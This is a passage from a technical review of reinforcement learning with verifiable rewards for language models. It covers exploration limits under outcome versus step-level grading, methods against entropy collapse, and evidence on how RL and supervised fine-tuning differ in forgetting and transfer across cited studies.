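- The model computes fixed features of the text, and training changes only the last, linear layer.
- Each prompt has exactly one right response, *N* tokens long, with *V* possible tokens at each position.
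- Some setting of the layer, with weights of length 1, scores the right next token above every other by at least a margin γ, provided the tokens so far are right.
- The grader makes no mistakes.

With outcome grades, a response earns 1 only if all *N* tokens are right. Let α be the probability that the policy generating the rollouts gives to the right response. To bring the error on such prompts down to ε, a version of the policy gradient needs about

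$$T \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon}$$

updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 1/α is essentially the waiting time for a first success. If the starting model does no better than chance on a prompt, α is *V*^−*N*, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the length of the response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no other method using outcome grades can avoid this in the worst case.

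With step-level grades, the number of tries needed no longer grows exponentially with the length of the response. If the grader can confirm after each token that the response is right so far, the model can search one position at a time. With *V* tokens to choose from at each of *N* positions, this takes at most about *N* × *V* tries instead of *V*^*N*. In the experiment, which had 128 positions and 32 tokens to choose from, that is 4,096 tries instead of roughly 10^192.

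The experiment used 32 clusters of similar prompts. For four of them, the starting model gave the right response a probability below 10⁻¹². Training ran for 4,000 updates with 1,024 rollouts each, or about 128,000 attempts per cluster. By the end, the probability of the right response in those four clusters had risen under step-level grades but was still near zero under outcome grades. Clusters that started with a reasonable probability improved under outcome grades too.

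Some of these assumptions do not hold for real models. A question usually has many correct completions, so the relevant measure is the pass rate, which can be far higher than the probability of any single completion. Training also changes a real network's features, and progress on easier prompts can raise the pass rate on a hard one. The step-level grader in the proof is unrealistically good because it can recognize the one correct response from any prefix.

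The theory still helps show what repeated passes can achieve. A hundred passes with 16 attempts each give 1,600 attempts at a prompt. At a constant pass rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 80%. At one in a million, it is 0.16%, and ten times as many passes would raise it only to 1.6%. In practice, *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalled on problems its starting model almost never solved in up to 128 attempts, and that neither larger batches nor longer runs helped.

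Two other experiments got past such a stall by adding information to the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a target that it initially produced about 0.5% of the time. Training with outcome grades failed, but rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. At the initial rate, about one in 200 attempts should succeed, so the failure was probably due more to the run's settings than to the theoretical barrier. On another reasoning task, outcome grades left the model at about 10%, while increasing rewards for each correct step took it above 90%.

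In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per problem, picked 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them before returning to GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose 9.8 points above the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The improvement came from at most 60 written solutions and from choosing problems to match the model's progress. Because a teacher supplied the solutions, the gain shows that RL can build on a new approach but not that RL found one.

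### Keeping the policy varied

An entropy bonus addresses this problem directly, but in the single-problem experiments, using the bonus alone soon turned the output into noise. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls this opposite danger "entropy explosion". High token entropy doesn't guarantee varied reasoning. In the paper's example, a high-entropy run shifted from varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps" to rigid openings such as "so" and "let".

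Asymmetric clipping, which *DAPO* calls Clip-Higher, raises only the upper limit on the probability ratio. The usual limit of 1.2 holds back rare tokens most, because a token at 1% stops contributing in that round once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms in theory and experiment that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it.

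Cui and colleagues changed how training treats the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov removes some of them from the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes in their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists a setting for KL-Cov that affects only 0.02% of tokens. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training library verl, gives the scores for Qwen2.5-32B.

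| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 35.6% | 22.3% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 52.2% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain over GRPO was only 2.0 points. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that none of these methods was consistently best, and one of its runs shows that long training can collapse. Clip-Cov on the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its completions had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none still contained a boxed answer. Because nearly every rollout failed, the model had little left to learn from.

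Larger groups of rollouts catch more rare successes. Xie and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 1 to 64 on three small models and two datasets, and test pass@1 rose by 4 to 17 points. The effect on coverage seems weaker. When Yue and colleagues went from 8 to 32 rollouts, pass@*k* improved slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large *k*. Adding an ordinary KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

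Training only on failures avoids the positive advantages that cause most of the collapse. This is consistent with the higher pass@*k* that Zhu and colleagues found when training this way.

Objectives that reward pass@*k* change how much each prompt counts. The derivative of pass@*k* with respect to the pass rate is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For *k* = 8, this weight is 7.5 at a pass rate of 0.01 but only 0.06 at a pass rate of 0.5, where at least one of eight attempts already succeeds 99.6% of the time. Updates therefore nearly stop on prompts the policy solves half the time, before it has sharpened much, and pass@1 on those prompts stays lower than it could be. MaxRL, which mixes such objectives for many values of *k*, usually improved pass@*k* without holding back pass@1.

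*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) samples the starting model before training to find individual prompts it rarely solves, then protects them from sharpening. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping these prompts solvable. The estimates of how often the model solves each prompt are noisy, so some rarely solved prompts go unprotected, while other prompts keep more entropy than necessary.

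The benefits of RL may not require much loss of variety. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the starting model wrote the completions, but the RL-trained model's choice of token was substituted at a few positions. With one model, this method reached a pass@1 of 19.0%, close to the trained model's 19.8%, and a pass@256 of 67.5%, about six points above both the starting and trained models. Most of RL's changes to the wording were apparently unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

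Only some of these remedies have evidence that they increase the number of useful passes. The entropy bonus did so in single-problem training, and resetting the reference model and optimizer did so in *Scaling Up RL*. MaxRL's wider coverage of its training prompts also gives later passes more to learn from. Clip-Higher and KL-Cov raised scores, but those gains don't show whether a hundredth pass would still help. Larger groups mostly replace several passes that each sample a few rollouts per prompt with one pass that samples many.

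## What the trained policy forgets and what it transfers

A model uses the same parameters for mathematics, chemistry and conversation, so training it on one of them can make it worse at the others. Researchers call this forgetting, and they call it transfer when training improves performance on tasks outside the training set. A developer planning a hundred passes over the same prompts needs to know how much those passes will worsen the model's performance on other tasks.

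Several studies have found that RLVR causes less forgetting than SFT. The usual explanation is that a policy trained on its own completions tends to end up close to the model it started from.

### The nearest policy that solves the prompt

The KL divergence of a policy π from the starting model π₀ is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Many policies can solve a prompt every time, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, work out which of them is nearest to the starting model. Let *p*₀ be the starting model's pass rate. Let π₀⁺ be the starting model with its wrong completions removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. For any policy that writes only right completions,

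$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0^{+}) - \log p_0$$

The last term is the same for all such policies, and the first is zero only when π equals π₀⁺. The nearest solution therefore keeps the right completions in their original proportions, at a distance of −log *p*₀.

In the earlier example, the policy started with probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.7 for the wrong completion C. These are the distances of some policies that solve the prompt, or very nearly do:

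| Policy | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Two thirds A, one third B | 1.20 |
| RL after 1,000 updates (98% A) | 1.53 |
| Only A | 1.61 |
| Only B | 2.30 |

If a policy writes only one text, its distance from the starting model equals the starting model's total SFT loss on that text. For a 5,000-token solution written by a stronger model, with a loss of about one bit per token, the distance is about 3,500 nats. If the starting model's pass rate is 0.01, the nearest policy that always solves the problem is 4.6 nats away. SFT rarely trains a model to write only the given text, but every pass pushes it in that direction.

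Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient converges to the nearest solution. They treat each update as two steps, first keeping only the successes and then fitting the policy to them. The proof requires the fit to be exact, or the total error over all updates to be finite. It also requires a family of policies with a convenient mathematical shape. The paper acknowledges that neural networks generally lack this shape.

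The example with A, B and C shows what can happen when the first condition fails. One gradient step does not fit the successes exactly, and the failure rate falls only about as fast as one over the number of updates, so the errors add up without limit. RL therefore ended at 98% A instead of two thirds. This was only slightly closer to the starting model than SFT on A would have ended, but much closer than SFT on B. RL's main advantage may be that it does not pull the model towards a text it would hardly ever write.

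### Digits and clothing

To test whether distance predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat the training hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For each digit, the network had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for an image of a 6.

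RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. SFT forgot more about clothing than RL did at the same accuracy on parity. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence on the digit task, all the methods fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

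The 96% figure is for *D*(π₀‖π), the divergence of the trained model from the starting model averaged over the starting model's outputs. The theorem is about the reverse divergence, *D*(π‖π₀), which explained 93%.

A third version of SFT drew its labels from the nearest solution, meaning the starting network's own probabilities restricted to the right parity. This version forgot less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. In this task, the distribution a method trained towards mattered more than whether the method was RL or SFT.

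### Forgetting in language models

In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. They used no KL penalty in RL.

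RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. With SFT, performance on the old tasks fell as accuracy on the new task rose. This happened for all three new tasks, most sharply for mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 had written the solutions. Using models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did not improve the trade-off for SFT on chemistry. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, less than in the toy task. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in their estimates.

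Benchmark scores can fall because a model has changed the form of its answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a measure where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs are unchanged, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than the form of the model's answers.

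### Whether the data or the objective protects the model

RL differs from SFT in two ways: it trains on the policy's own completions, and it gives failures a negative weight. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO and a version of RL that trained only on successes both caused little forgetting. SFT caused more, as did a method that trained on right and wrong answers written by other models. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on whether the policy wrote the completions, not on the negative weights.

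Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with more models and tasks. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop across the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, they used solutions generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and filtered for correctness. They ran REINFORCE without a baseline, so failures got no negative weight. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

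| Model | Method | IFEval: gain | Drop | MMLU: gain | Drop | Countdown: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
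| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO usually learned more than REINFORCE, but both forgot far less than SFT. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Some of the losses after SFT look too large to be explained by lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate in open-ended conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. The model had probably stopped answering ordinary requests normally. Sheikh's experiments suggest that a few updates can reverse such damage.

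Each model in the study trained on only one task, although Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the study as training on several tasks in sequence. The results therefore don't show whether small losses would add up over a long sequence.

### Old completions and new ones

One of Chen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the theory of the nearest solution. Their Self-SFT is rejection sampling from the starting model, with five completions per prompt. With unlimited samples, this method would be the same as the one used for the digit labels that caused the least forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lost 34.6 points on the other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 0.3 with GRPO. Self-SFT also moved the model almost ten times as far from its starting point as GRPO did.

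The number of samples probably explains the difference. The digit task has only ten possible answers, so sampled labels can represent the starting network's probabilities well. Five long completions are a tiny sample of everything a language model might write, and training on them twice makes those five more likely. *On-Policy Distillation* likewise attributes the harm from SFT on a model's own completions to finite batches.

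Chen and colleagues then had the current policy generate new completions at the start of each epoch. They trained this version, Iterative-SFT, until it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT, and it forgot little or nothing compared with GRPO. Self-SFT forgot heavily after only two epochs. Like Sheikh's experiment, this comparison supports the first premise of the argument for repeated passes, although it changed both the age of the completions and the policy that generated them.

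Forgetting also depended on the learning rate. With a rate one tenth as high, Self-SFT forgot less, but it did not reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten epochs. A developer can therefore make more passes over fixed texts by taking smaller steps, but the model will learn less.

### Where the KL explanation falls short

Chen and colleagues also tested KL divergence as a predictor and found a correlation with forgetting of only 0.52. Some of their runs contradict the simple rule that a larger distance means more forgetting:

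| Run | Distance | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Self-SFT on MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO on Countdown | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT on MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |

With both models, the GRPO run moved further but forgot less. Distances on different tasks may not be comparable, because a longer completion has more tokens on which the two models being compared can differ. Within each task, GRPO had the smallest distance and the smallest drop, as the theory predicts, but the order of the two SFT methods was sometimes reversed.

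Chen and colleagues instead picture a model's abilities as humps in a probability distribution. SFT stretches the policy to cover samples from the new task's hump, while RL samples from the policy itself and shifts it towards higher reward. In a simulation where the policy had a single hump, RL forgot slightly more than SFT because it moved the whole hump to the new task. With two humps, which is closer to a model with many abilities, RL moved one and left the other almost untouched. When they placed the new task further away, RL began to forget too. Developers who use RL to teach something unfamiliar may therefore see forgetting, although RL with outcome grades would rarely succeed on such a task in the first place.

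### A card game and a walk through New York

A trained policy can forget old tasks, and it can transfer what it learned to new versions of the task it was trained on. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision model on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

In the card game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and in the test had to use relative ones, such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the rule in force. Each task had one version in text and one with images. Chu and colleagues also kept the rules the same and changed the images, from black suits to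 red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some SFT, and used equal compute. The table shows accuracy on the changed versions.

| Change | Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Rule | Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Rule | Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
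| Rule | Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Appearance | Cards, images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Appearance | Navigation, images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but some of the changes were small. The test in other cities had only 18 routes, so SFT's decline there was one route, while RL's gain was eleven. On the card game, RL's gains under the new rule were only three or four points.

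Confusing "north" with "left" doesn't fully explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. The commands for going forward and stopping were the same under both rules, and this score counts single moves, so a model that had only failed to learn the new turns should still have got the other moves right. SFT seems to have damaged the model's handling of any prompt that differed from its training. RL failed to restore accuracy when Chu and colleagues started it from a heavily overfitted SFT model.

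The RL runs also had features that ordinary RLVR lacks. The model could try again after a message from the checker. In the text version of the card game, RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 0.5 points with one attempt and by 6.0 points with ten. The navigation checker graded every move instead of giving a single grade for the whole route.

### Disputes about the SFT data

The study's SFT runs trained on one kind of expert answer under one rule, which is a narrow basis for the slogan its title has become. Since every training prompt stated the same rule, a model could ignore it without doing worse in training. Training on prompts with several different rules would test whether SFT fails to generalize or just learned to ignore a rule that never changed. But RL trained on the same unchanging prompts and still improved, so the prompts alone cannot explain the gap between the two methods.

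Chu and colleagues also tried more varied SFT data for the card game, with prompts that contained earlier mistakes and the checker's messages. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself causes the memorization, rather than the data. That conclusion is too broad, because the more varied data still used only one rule.

Hou and colleagues, whose matched comparison was described with the SFT experiments, got SFT to transfer nearly as well as RL by training on many more solutions to the same problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes RL's advantage to the data, in this case for models that read images, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap.

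Training length also matters. In Ren and colleagues' SFT runs, scores outside mathematics fell early and then recovered, but in Chu and colleagues' runs, SFT lost accuracy under the new rules as training continued. Ren and colleagues trained on long reasoning with checks of intermediate results, while the card game's answers were short formulas, which may be easier to memorize without learning a method.

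### General abilities in the 2026 experiments

More solutions per problem helped transfer in the experiment by Hou and colleagues but did not prevent forgetting in the one by Bansal and colleagues, who compared their one-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks outside mathematics. RL left the scores essentially unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average, whether it used one written solution per problem or all the available ones.

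The two methods' training settings differed more than their prompts did. The learning rate listed for SFT is 40 times the RL rate, and RL also had a small KL penalty. The larger steps may account for some of the forgetting, as they did in Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is stronger on this point because they tried similar ranges of learning rates for both methods.

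Bansal and colleagues also combined the methods by averaging an RL update and an SFT update calculated from the same parameters. The resulting model kept its general abilities about as well as a model trained with RL alone, and its pass@32 was higher than that of any other method using one solution per problem. Its pass@1 was lower than with either method alone. Training on written solutions therefore need not cause forgetting if the model is also trained on its own completions.

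Dash and colleagues compared RL with SFT on a stronger model's answers in a setting closer to product development. During RL, a 20-billion-parameter language model graded the completions against checklists, and the trained model scored 84.2% on IFEval. SFT on the outputs of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 81.9% and lowered the mathematics scores. Because the grades didn't come from fixed rules, the result supports training on a model's own completions more than RLVR in particular.

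### How many passes the models made

None of these studies set out to test repetition under RL, and most of their runs were short.

| Study | RL passes | RL attempts per prompt | SFT passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | 1 | 64 | 1 or 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | 10 | 2, or 10 in some Self-SFT runs |
| Bansal and colleagues | up to 10 | up to 320 | 5 or more |

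Chu and colleagues report compute rather than the number of passes over the prompts. Their card game must have repeated many hands, because with face cards worth 10 there are at most 715 different sets of four values. But they did not compare training on a few hands many times with training on many hands once.

Bansal and colleagues' runs are the best evidence that RL can train on the same prompt several times without making the model forget, though their ten passes are far fewer than the hundreds in Lambert's claim. Repetition does not always increase forgetting in SFT either, since Kopiczko and colleagues reported no additional forgetting over many epochs.

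The theory is only partly reassuring about longer runs. The distance to the nearest solution depends on the starting pass rate, not the number of passes, but the policy may keep moving after it has solved the prompt. In the example with A and B, the distance grew from 1.39 after a hundred updates to 1.53 after a thousand, while the pass rate rose by less than one point. The distance could never exceed 1.61 by much, because A was a likely completion from the start. But a 2,000-token completion whose tokens each started with a probability of 0.95 lies at a distance of about 103, so a policy that settled on one such text would end far from where it began. Entropy collapse could therefore undo part of the protection from training on the policy's own completions.

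A policy that forgets little may also transfer little. In the experiment that varied the reuse factor, Tan and colleagues found only weak transfer outside mathematics. A developer making hundreds of passes can measure the KL divergence on the training prompts during training, without any data from older tasks. The developer would still need to test the older abilities directly, because GRPO on Countdown produced a large KL divergence and no forgetting, while Self-SFT on MMLU produced a small divergence and a lot of forgetting.
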